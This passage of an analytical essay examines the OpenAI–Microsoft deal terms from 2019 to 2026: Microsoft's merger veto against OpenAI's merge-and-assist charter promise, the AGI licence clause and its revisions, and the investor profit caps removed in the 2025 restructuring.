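Suppose it is early 2020 and the 2019 terms are in force. A rival lab has made a breakthrough, and OpenAI's board estimates that the rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The board believes the rival is careful and shares OpenAI's values, and wants to keep OpenAI's promise to help it.

The board first has to decide that the conditions are met, and nothing in the reported terms gave Microsoft a say in that decision. Getting the information would be harder, because the rival would have to show OpenAI enough of its work for the board to believe the estimate.

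Next, OpenAI stops competing by canceling its largest training runs and moving its staff to other work. GeekWire's account of the memo does not include research plans among the major decisions, so the board could probably do this alone.

Microsoft would have disliked OpenAI keeping this promise. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email of July 14, 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure revenue, not from its return on the investment. A lab that stops training large models needs much less of Azure. Microsoft could have responded by declining to invest again, which would have hurt OpenAI badly if the rival failed and OpenAI had to restart training.

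OpenAI could also share its knowledge by publishing unreleased results or explaining its methods to the rival's engineers, as long as it didn't disclose Microsoft's confidential information. Safety research would be the easiest to share, since OpenAI had already promised in its charter to promote it across the field.

Lending staff would have been just as simple. OpenAI was still small, and perhaps a few dozen of its employees would have made a real difference to another lab. Lending them would have required their consent but not Microsoft's. Even if OpenAI's managers had refused to lend anyone, they could have done little under California law to stop employees from joining a competitor.

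Whether OpenAI could have handed over trained models is less certain. If Microsoft's commercial licence to OpenAI's technology was non-exclusive, OpenAI could have given the rival the same models. If Microsoft had exclusive rights to a model, as it reportedly obtained for GPT-3 in September 2020, OpenAI would have needed its permission. The licence also had a limit at AGI, which *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces through OpenAI's public statements. That limit would not have freed OpenAI to share its 2020 models, which were plainly not AGI.

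OpenAI would probably also have needed Microsoft's consent to share computing power with a rival, because Microsoft was building OpenAI's new supercomputers on Azure. That computing power might have been of little use to some rivals, such as DeepMind, which already had access to Google's computers.

Finally, suppose the rival proposes a merger or offers to buy OpenAI. Microsoft could block the deal. OpenAI could not get around the refusal by closing down and returning the investors' money, because Microsoft could also block dissolution and distributions. It could very likely have blocked a sale of OpenAI's main assets too, although the memo's list of such decisions, at least as GeekWire reports it, does not mention one.

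So OpenAI could have stopped competing and given the rival a good deal of help without Microsoft's agreement. It would have needed that agreement to combine with the rival, and might have needed it to provide models or computing power.

### Whether this betrayed the charter

On these facts, Amodei's remark that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" was too strong. Microsoft's power to block mergers left OpenAI free to stop competing, which is what matters most in a race. Researchers could have moved to the rival within weeks, whereas a merger between two labs might have required many months and a regulatory review, and the trigger allows only about two years.

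Still, Amodei had good reasons to care about mergers. 龙, relaying Roose's reporting, says Amodei thought an acquisition was the most likely way for OpenAI to carry out the commitment. A merger is hard to reverse, whereas a board that cancels its training runs can restart them six months later, perhaps after a change of directors or a call from a worried investor. A rival that knows this may not risk slowing down to test its system. A merger also has an established legal process, while two competitors who just agree that one will stop competing may be breaking antitrust law, even if their aim is safety.

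In 2019, too, the rival was quite likely to be Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that June that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. According to GeekWire, Google's progress was one of his reasons for investing in OpenAI. If DeepMind had been the project closest to AGI, Amodei's favourite commitment would have required OpenAI, which Microsoft had funded to catch up with Google, to help Google instead. Microsoft had the power to refuse, and in this case, the one that mattered most, it would almost certainly have used it.

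A defender of the deal could reply that this is normal, because investors who buy a large stake in a young company usually ask for a veto over mergers, which can completely change what they own. If Microsoft had no veto, OpenAI could have taken its $1 billion in July and merged with Google the next month. Wetter's testimony, as reported by AIChief, gives this view some support, because it explained that all the limited partners had decision rights. If so, OpenAI did not give Microsoft a special power, and Microsoft's control came from the size of its investment.

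That is a fair defence of Microsoft, which had made no promise to help anyone's rivals, but it works less well for OpenAI. A veto over mergers is ordinary in a company that exists to earn a return for its investors. OpenAI, however, had publicly said that it would help a rival in certain circumstances, and it needed an unusual term to protect that promise. Reportedly, Amodei asked for one, and Altman either failed to get it or never tried.

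A better objection is that the commitment was vague. OpenAI had left the specifics to later agreements, and courts are generally reluctant to enforce a promise to agree on something later, so no rival could have sued OpenAI for continuing to compete. On this view, Microsoft's veto took nothing away, since nobody had a right to the merger. The same vagueness would have made an exemption hard to negotiate. Microsoft's lawyers would have asked who decides whether a project is safety-conscious, and OpenAI's charter did not specify this.

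But the veto did limit the board's freedom to act. After the deal, directors who wanted to keep the promise by merging needed permission from Microsoft, which had a strong interest in refusing. Even if the promise was too vague for a court to enforce, it could have guided the directors as long as nobody else could overrule them.

The charter later had some legal weight. A notice at the front of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement with investors, gives the mission and the charter's principles priority over any obligation to make a profit. The notice could have protected OpenAI from investors who complained that it had sacrificed their returns to help a rival, but it would not have let anyone force OpenAI to help. Because priority over profit does not imply priority over an approval right, Microsoft could probably have accepted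 the notice and still refused a merger.

The merger block therefore seriously weakened one commitment in the charter by closing off the most durable way to keep it. Amodei was right that the term conflicted with the promise, but the exemption he wanted would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, which would have made any step in the example difficult.

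### What became of the commitment

OpenAI is not known to have ever invoked the commitment. In a passage that thezvi quotes, The New Yorker says that June 2025, when Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started" toward superintelligence, was arguably the point at which the charter called for OpenAI to consider working with its competitors. That reading is unconvincing because the commitment depends on another project being about to reach AGI first, and Altman was describing progress in general. He could believe both that AGI was close and that OpenAI was ahead, in which case the promise would not apply.

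OpenAI came closest to merging with a safety-minded rival in November 2023, for reasons that had little to do with its charter. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, written during the crisis, that the directors had approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman as chief executive. The idea did not get far.

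On paper, Anthropic's focus on safety made it close to the kind of project the charter describes, but the directors were looking for a new chief executive. There is no report that they thought Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years, or that they mentioned the commitment. OpenAI also had the more popular product, ChatGPT, so it would have been an odd candidate to stop competing and help a rival.

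The talks ended too early to test Microsoft's veto, but it would very likely have mattered, because Microsoft's approval rights were still in place two years later. Amazon and Google, its main rivals in cloud computing, had both invested in Anthropic by then. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome of the crisis would have been for OpenAI's people to leave and "go to our competition."

Microsoft also had a faster way to stop a merger it disliked. By the evening after the dismissal, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him, at a cost Nadella put at roughly $25 billion. If the board had kept pursuing a merger with Anthropic, OpenAI might have had few staff left to bring to it. That week, the threat to hire OpenAI's staff probably gave Microsoft more power than the partnership agreement did.

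OpenAI's newer statement of principles, published on April 26, 2026, leaves out the promise to step aside for a safer project (Euronews, 2026; Index.vn). Index.vn calls this a complete reversal of the charter's position on competition and says OpenAI now implicitly puts staying competitive first. OpenAI also recognises, in a line quoted by Index.vn, that its influence has grown considerably. By Willison's account, the AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement appeared to end the day after the statement came out, though nothing suggests that one caused the other.

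A few weeks earlier, in a post on his personal blog quoted by Euronews, Altman had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things. He argued that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This is a serious argument against merge-and-assist, because if the main danger is one organisation in sole control of AGI, it is a mistake for the second-best lab to hand its people and computers to the leader. OpenAI had also promised in its charter not to help concentrate power unduly, and a merger of the two strongest labs might have done that.

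But wide sharing doesn't stop labs from racing, because two labs that both intend to give everyone access can still skip six months of testing to be first. Altman's argument is a reason to prefer a different remedy, such as an agreement among all the leading labs to slow down together, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a race. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in dropping the promise by 2026, since keeping it could have meant giving up a business with annual revenue of more than $20 billion.

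OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the commitment. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, two months after the new principles, with the wording about a value-aligned, safety-conscious project unchanged. Headlines saying that OpenAI will no longer step aside therefore go slightly beyond the documents. But the promise may have lapsed in practice some time ago. According to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker, insiders say the charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

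Microsoft's position has changed too. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft alongside its conversion. Microsoft holds 27% of the new company, far short of the majority that gave it a veto under the old partnership. It is unclear whether the new agreement includes a separate right to approve mergers.

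## The limit on Microsoft's rights once AGI is reached

The merger block gave Microsoft power over OpenAI, but the AGI clause limited what Microsoft had bought. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI, so if OpenAI's board decided that a new system was AGI, Microsoft had no right to use it. The companies kept some form of this limit until April 2026, though they rewrote it in 2023 and again in October 2025.

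### The clause in 2019

Two days after the announcement, Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that Microsoft's role as preferred partner covered only technology short of AGI. As techyes quotes it, the 2019 contract puts the charter's definition of AGI in the singular, a change that could matter in a dispute.

Suppose OpenAI had one model that outperformed lawyers, another that outperformed radiologists and a dozen more for other occupations. Together they might fit the charter's phrase "highly autonomous systems," but no single model would be "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms people at most work. Microsoft's lawyers would surely have pointed out this difference.

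The definition doesn't settle who applies it. The clearest public answer is from 2023, when OpenAI wrote on its website, "The board determines when we've attained AGI," quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. OpenAI added that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft," according to Fanatical Futurist (2023). The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft's executives had accepted a provision of this kind when they first negotiated the deal, so the board probably had this power from the start. It is unclear whether the directors had to consult experts, show Microsoft their evidence or give notice.

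The decision was up to the nonprofit's board. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on that board but had not taken it. If Microsoft had, its representative might have voted on whether Microsoft's own licence covered OpenAI's most valuable system.

After a declaration of AGI, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. That describes the clause shortly before October 2025, though Brockman's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests a similar division in 2019. Microsoft's products would have kept working after the declaration but fallen behind as OpenAI's newer models improved.

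Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid work better than people do, but costs almost as much to run as the people it would replace. It would meet the 2019 definition of AGI but earn very little. Under the 2019 contract, the board could declare the system AGI regardless of its earnings, and Microsoft would have no rights to it. The board could also choose not to declare it AGI, since nothing in the public descriptions suggests a duty to do so, and Microsoft could then use the system like any other licensed technology.

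### What the clause was for

The clause was meant to prevent a single company from gaining ownership of AGI by paying for the research. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry during their fight with Musk. The exhibits in techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) include an August 2017 email to Musk from his chief of staff, Shivon Zilis, about a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever. She wrote that their one non-negotiable demand appeared to be a firm guarantee that no single person would have "absolute control of AGI." An unlimited licence for Microsoft would have created the same problem with a corporation instead of a person.

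No published account credits Amodei with the AGI clause. He may have asked for it, since only the first item on his ranked list is known. He had also already objected to selling AGI to governments. But Brockman and Sutskever were arguing against concentrated control of AGI two years before the deal, so they are at least as likely to have wanted the limit.

Microsoft seems to have accepted this limit readily. The Information reports that the company's executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. An email from an earlier internal debate at Microsoft, quoted by GeekWire, supports this. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, wrote that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI." OpenAI, by contrast, told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the most its investors could earn, so each side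 could think it had the better deal.

The clause had a large gap as a safety measure, because it governed who owned AGI but did not restrict the release of dangerous models short of AGI. A model that was very good at hacking into power stations but poor at most paid work would count as pre-AGI technology, and Microsoft's licence would cover it. The clause also did not require OpenAI to be careful after declaring AGI. Once Microsoft's rights had ended, OpenAI could have sold the system to another company or released it without testing.

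Brockman described a different safeguard for models that preceded AGI. He told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," and that it would refuse to license something if doing so conflicted with its mission. This option would have been more useful than the AGI clause for every model OpenAI built in the following years. But Brockman said this in an email to a reporter, and by 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and that only a declaration of AGI put that access at risk. Either the option was narrower than Brockman suggested or OpenAI gave it up in a later agreement.

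### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion.

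Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned summary of court filings, gives the target payout on each of Microsoft's main investments: $20 billion on the 2019 money, $12 billion on the 2021 money and $60 billion on the $10 billion it committed in January 2023. These add up to $92 billion, so the threshold was close to the point at which OpenAI's technology could pay Microsoft everything it was due. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want this threshold, since it would lose access only to systems valuable enough to have repaid it.

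The test is a poor measure of intelligence. A chatbot with a huge audience and plenty of advertising might earn $100 billion without being able to do most people's jobs. The expensive system in the example can do those jobs but can't produce the profit, so under this test it isn't AGI and Microsoft's licence covers it.

The answer would be less clear if the system earned little because OpenAI gave it away. The reported test measures the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could argue that the system would earn $100 billion if sold at a normal price. The two companies would then have to argue about hypothetical customers and prices.

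It is also doubtful that the profit test replaced the board's judgment. In 2023 OpenAI still said publicly that its board would use the charter's definition to decide whether AGI had been reached, and the passages quoted at the time do not mention profits. TechRepublic describes two possible triggers, a declaration by the board or technology reaching a set level of profitability. Willison's quotation includes the word "only," which suggests a single test.

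The companies' behaviour fits two triggers, a board decision and a profit test, better than a profit test alone. The Information wrote in 2025 that OpenAI might cut off Microsoft's access if its board decided that AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft would have had little reason to fear this if AGI had required $100 billion in potential profits, because OpenAI was unprofitable. The board had therefore probably kept some power of its own. In that case, it could have declared the expensive system AGI in 2024, and Microsoft would have cited the profit test in reply.

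Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* took the December 2024 report at face value and described OpenAI as "more stuck with Microsoft than the reverse," because it could not take its computing business to Amazon or Google for a better price. OpenAI did depend on Microsoft for computing, but if the board could still declare AGI without meeting the profit test, Microsoft was less secure than the article implies.

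### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 few people in the industry still considered AGI a fantasy, and the clause became one of the main subjects of the companies' long negotiation. Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models. According to TechRepublic, the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. A declaration of AGI could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best systems after years of being discouraged from building a replacement.

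People outside the two companies were already arguing about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In a complaint that HackerNoon reproduced, Musk alleged that it had, and that it then kept the technology closed for profit. He cited Microsoft scientists, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. If Musk was right, Microsoft's licence should not have covered GPT-4.

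His argument was weak, since GPT-4 did not outperform people at most paid work and the scientists had called it incomplete. He was also trying to win a lawsuit and promote a rival AI company. But the quotation must have been awkward for Microsoft, because its researchers had an interest in making GPT-4 sound historic, while its licence depended on the model falling short of AGI.

Altman came to doubt that AGI would arrive at a clear moment. On a livestream on October 28, 2025, the day OpenAI announced its new terms with Microsoft, he described AGI as "this process over a number of years that we're in the middle of." aggregoctt's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that he preferred a more specific goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He may well be right that AGI will arrive gradually, but a process lasting several years doesn't give a licence the end date it needs.

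### October 2025: a panel, and rights after AGI

The October agreement, which OpenAI announced alongside its corporate restructuring, still left it to OpenAI to declare AGI but added an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. OpenAI did not say who would choose the experts, how many there would be or what evidence they would see.

As announced, the panel would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI built AGI but did not declare it, there was no stated way for Microsoft or anyone else to ask the panel for a ruling. The arrangement protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which it had been worried about, but did not address a late one.

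The agreement also reduced what would happen if the panel said yes:

| Microsoft's rights | Before AGI | After the panel verifies AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence | Licence continues through 2032 and includes models built after AGI, but exclusivity ends |
| Confidential research methods | Access until 2030 at the latest | Access ends |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Continues | Ends |
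| Selling developers access to OpenAI's models | Only through Azure | Azure loses its exclusivity |

The change in the first row reversed the purpose of the 2019 clause. Microsoft would now have a licence to AGI itself until 2032. OpenAI's only condition was "appropriate safety guardrails," which it did not define.

OpenAI could still have kept an AGI from Microsoft in one way, by using it only internally. The agreement classed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, and Microsoft's rights to research would end once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could therefore use the expensive system through 2032 if OpenAI sold it, but would lose its rights after that verification if OpenAI decided the system cost too much to sell and used it only in its own laboratory. This matters because a lab might well use its first AGI internally for some time to speed up its own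 research.

The system's low earnings might also have mattered to the panel, depending on the definition it applied. In February 2026, when OpenAI was announcing new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they did not include the definition (OpenAI, 2026). If it still contained the $100 billion figure, a panel of computer scientists could have had to judge a profit forecast.

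Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI had been declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, but OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft acted on this freedom quickly. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the company was building its own frontier models to reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

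### April 2026: payments without AGI

Two months after calling the AGI process unchanged, the companies announced terms that left out AGI. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage and up to a fixed total.

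Particle News puts the revenue share at 20% and the maximum at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying as soon as the panel verified AGI, which would have saved it about $4 billion a year on annual revenue of $20 billion. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to resist. The April terms removed that incentive, so the companies now have less money at stake when they discuss how close AGI is.

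Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead. They are almost certainly right about the licence and the payments. If OpenAI released the expensive system today, Microsoft could use it until 2032 and would collect its share of revenue until 2030 or until the payments reached the maximum, whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods are less certain. In October the companies had agreed that Microsoft's access to those methods would end with the panel's decision or in 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement covers "models and products" and does not mention research or the panel. The October term may therefore still apply. If it does, an AGI declaration could still end some of Microsoft's rights, including those to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

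### Protection or bluff

The AGI clause looks stronger given that OpenAI would not have needed a court's permission to act on it. OpenAI could have declared AGI and stopped delivering new models, leaving Microsoft to sue. If the contract left the decision to the board, Microsoft might then have had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, which is generally much harder than showing that they were wrong. The finance columnist Matt Levine joked in a 2023 piece, which Willison quotes, that OpenAI would pay its investors their capped return and say "bye," and they would have "no legal recourse." The joke is a fair reading of the terms OpenAI had described in public.

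Sceptics can argue that OpenAI's legal right to limit Microsoft was of little use while it depended on Microsoft. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers and expected to need more of its money. In a May 2023 text message among the trial exhibits that techyes lists, Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI," whatever its formal rights. Events that November gave his worry some support. The board used its clearest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he was back within a week. If the directors could not make that decision last, they would have struggled to defend a declaration of AGI that cost Microsoft tens of billions of dollars.

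The limit might also have applied too late. OpenAI might have recognised AGI only after customers had used a model for some months, when Microsoft could already have had a copy. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products. OpenAI could easily have withheld future models, but removing any copy Microsoft already had would have required Microsoft to delete it voluntarily or a judge to order the deletion.

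Although these are good reasons to doubt that the clause would have kept AGI out of Microsoft's hands, it could still be valuable in a negotiation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Microsoft valued access to OpenAI's AGI at $500 billion and thought there was a 5% chance of a declaration that would hold up. Removing the clause would then have been worth $25 billion to Microsoft, so it might bargain hard over a term that many people found absurd. The 2025 negotiation is also hard to explain if Microsoft's lawyers thought the clause was worthless.

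So the clause was probably more useful as bargaining power than as protection, and OpenAI used it to bargain. In October 2025 it gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI. The announced concessions to OpenAI in the same agreement were mostly commercial, such as Microsoft's support for the restructuring and more freedom for OpenAI to choose its computing suppliers and work with other companies. The companies settled these terms together, so it is impossible to tell what OpenAI received for the AGI clause alone. But apart from the undefined guardrails, the published terms contain no new safety commitment from Microsoft.

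## Nonprofit control and the cap on investors' returns

The AGI clause would have protected OpenAI's mission only after OpenAI had built AGI. Until then, the mission depended on the nonprofit board's control over the capped-profit company and the limit on its investors' returns.

### How OpenAI designed the company

The nonprofit was OpenAI LP's general partner, which meant it ran the business, and investors and employees were limited partners. Their paperwork opened with a warning in a big purple box, and OpenAI said in its March 2019 announcement that all of them had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

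Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* quotes similar terms from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, a later company in which Microsoft held its stake. The agreement stated that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to make one. The company could put all its cash into research without owing its investors anything.

To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, so he had duties to both sides once Microsoft invested. The published rule did not clearly cover his position, because a seat on an investor's board is not a financial stake in the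 partnership, though OpenAI may have handled the conflict in some other way.

In the announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a race, even if investors then received reduced payouts or none. This went further than the charter's wording, and it supports Amodei's view that a merger was a serious way to keep the promise. Four months later Microsoft had a veto over mergers, so although it had to accept that the mission might cost it its whole return, it could refuse a merger that would have that effect.

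Amodei's part in the design is unknown. The announcement, which Brockman and Sutskever signed, does not mention him, and he was not on the board that voted on the new structure. His one known proposal for the for-profit arm, the 2018 rule about democratic and human rights norms, failed. He did have an indirect influence, because he had helped write the charter that OpenAI made the company's first obligation, but this does not show that he devised the cap or the board's powers.

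### Microsoft's multiple

OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft was not part of that round, and OpenAI refused to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. At the first-round multiple, Microsoft's $1 billion could have returned up to $100 billion. OpenAI said only that it expected later multiples to be lower. Because OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, the unsigned online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* rejects the label "capped-profit company" and describes OpenAI as a company that tends to negotiate caps.

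The target payouts in Ithildin's summary of the court filings make it possible to work out Microsoft's multiples:

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Target payout | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | up to $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | about $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

So the multiple on the 2019 deal was probably 20, a fifth of the advertised ceiling. The later figures fit Altman's 2021 remark, recorded in the same post, that the cap was in "single digits now."

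In her internal July 2019 email, Amy Hood pointed out that the $20 billion cap was larger than 90% of public companies, apparently meaning their market value. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic," according to GeekWire. Her doubt was justified, because a limit that high would affect Microsoft only if OpenAI became one of the more valuable companies in the world.

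OpenAI could reply that investors needed a high limit because they would probably lose everything. If the only possible outcomes were the full payout and a total loss, a cap of 20 times its money would let Microsoft break even with a 5% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting. A cap of seven times would require a chance of about 14%. Harry Shum saw no immediate breakthrough when he visited OpenAI, which suggests that 5% was not an absurdly low estimate for 2019. Besides attracting money, the cap was meant to keep the gains from AGI from going to a few investors. OpenAI expected AGI to be worth far more than any of the caps, so on its own assumptions even a $20 billion payout would have left most of the value to the nonprofit.

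### A cap that grew by 20% a year

By 2023 the cap was no longer a fixed sum. That January Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about the memo at the trial, and Nadella confirmed the figures but added that the return could just as easily have been zero. According to GeekWire, a footnote in the memo showed the cap rising 20% a year from 2025.

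At 20% a year, the target would double about every 3.8 years. If the first increase came in 2025, the target would be about $110 billion that year, $191 billion in 2028 and $570 billion in 2034. In 2039 it would pass $1.4 trillion, more than 100 times what Microsoft had invested. By then, the lower multiples OpenAI negotiated after 2019 would have grown past the cap it gave its first investors.

With a fixed cap, the nonprofit knows how much OpenAI must pay out before the surplus belongs to the public. Once the cap grows, OpenAI must also pay fast enough to catch up with it. The arrangement had become something like a loan at 20% interest that OpenAI need never repay. The first increase alone would have been $18.4 billion, while OpenAI's entire 2025 revenue was a little over $20 billion and it was losing money. If the increase applied to whatever OpenAI had not yet paid, it would have had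 to give Microsoft nearly all its revenue that year just to keep the remaining amount from rising.

Other investors would also be paid before the nonprofit. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) reports, citing documents seen by Fortune, that Microsoft would recover its $13 billion on top of the $92 billion and other investors would receive up to $150 billion. On those figures, OpenAI would have to pay investors up to $255 billion, not counting any increases, before it fully owned itself again.

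There is a reasonable safety argument for letting a cap grow, though a lower growth rate would have curbed investors' impatience about as well. Under a fixed cap, $92 billion paid in 2040 is worth much less to Microsoft than the same sum paid in 2028, so Microsoft has a reason to press for early profits. If the cap grows, Microsoft loses less by waiting, and the board might meet less resistance when it wants to delay a product. An investor content with 10% a year would even gain by waiting, as long as it still expected OpenAI to pay. The high rate came at the nonprofit's expense, because the nonprofit was last in line to be paid.

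The cap also applied only to Microsoft's return on its investment, not to what it earned by renting computers to OpenAI or selling its own products built on OpenAI's models. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that Microsoft took in more than $30 billion of revenue connected with OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, including server rentals and Copilot sales. That figure is revenue, not profit, and Michael Wetter, the Microsoft executive, testified that the company's total spending connected with OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. Still, Hood had predicted in 2019 that Microsoft's main financial gain would come from Azure, where OpenAI had set no limit on its earnings.

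### What the board could refuse

Nonprofit control was the stronger of the two protections, at least legally. If OpenAI had a model that would earn $1 billion in its first year, and its safety researchers wanted that year for more tests, the board could order the delay. Investors who had signed the paperwork would have little ground for complaint. The board could also reject a lucrative customer, or spend the company's cash on safety research that would never produce a return.

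The directors also had a legal duty to use these powers for the mission. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware by lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, explains that the attorneys general could enforce this duty on the public's behalf. The signatories opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure, so they had an interest in presenting the old arrangement favorably. But Altman had praised the same safeguards to Congress in May 2023. He listed nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, a majority-independent board and the profit caps, and said that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

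None of this gave the board any money. In the example, OpenAI loses $1 billion by waiting and has to find it elsewhere, most likely from Microsoft. Something similar happened in 2022. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes at the time that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Kevin Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. The board was entitled to ignore that target, but doing so would have risked an investment far larger than all the donations the nonprofit had ever received.

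OpenAI's directors had no leverage when they dismissed Altman in 2023, mainly because the company depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power. Stratechery, writing that weekend, instead attributed their weakness to OpenAI not being a for-profit company with enough capital to be independent. But a conventional startup that relied on Microsoft in the same way would have been just as exposed, and a nonprofit with two or three competing suppliers would have been less so. OpenAI eventually found other suppliers. In November 2025, six days after completing its restructuring, it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business. By then it had more than $20 billion in annual revenue to bargain with, which it did not have in 2019.

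OpenAI's statements at the time make it easy to underestimate Microsoft's formal share of control. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake. That may well have been accurate, but Microsoft's veto depended on its share of the money contributed. Wetter acknowledged at trial that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the for-profit entity's capital. He also said Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is weak evidence that the veto did not matter, since OpenAI had little reason to submit a request it expected Microsoft to refuse.

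The nonprofit also had few staff. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Directors without their own staff must rely on company executives to tell them when a profitable plan is dangerous, and those executives usually want the plan to go ahead.

### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed giving up nonprofit control, but the restructuring it completed on October 28, 2025 kept that control and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation owns about 26% of the shares, but The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI Finally Finalize Their Terms of Divorce* reports that it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.

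The board can therefore still refuse a profitable course of action, though its duty to the mission has probably weakened. Under the old agreement, the mission took precedence over profit. *Not for Private Gain* says the law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and lets only shareholders sue over that balance. Conditions that OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general could make the board's duty stronger than this default.

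Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for shares worth about $135 billion. With one 20% increase, the cap would have been about $110 billion in 2025, payable over many years and only if OpenAI made enough profit. The shares were worth more, their value had no upper limit, and Microsoft could in principle sell them.

For the Foundation, the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Before, it received nothing until OpenAI had paid its investors, and then everything. Now it has a share of any gain. The table compares the two, using the $255 billion from the 2023 documents and leaving out the annual increases and later investors:

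| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $245 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | about $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if the total stays below about $345 billion. The annual increases would raise that threshold, to roughly $690 billion if investors' claims had doubled. The restructuring is therefore a sensible trade for a nonprofit that expects OpenAI to become an ordinary large company. But the cap existed for the case in which OpenAI builds AGI and it is worth as much as OpenAI has always said it would be, and in that case the trade is very bad for the nonprofit.

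### Musk v. Altman and Microsoft's role

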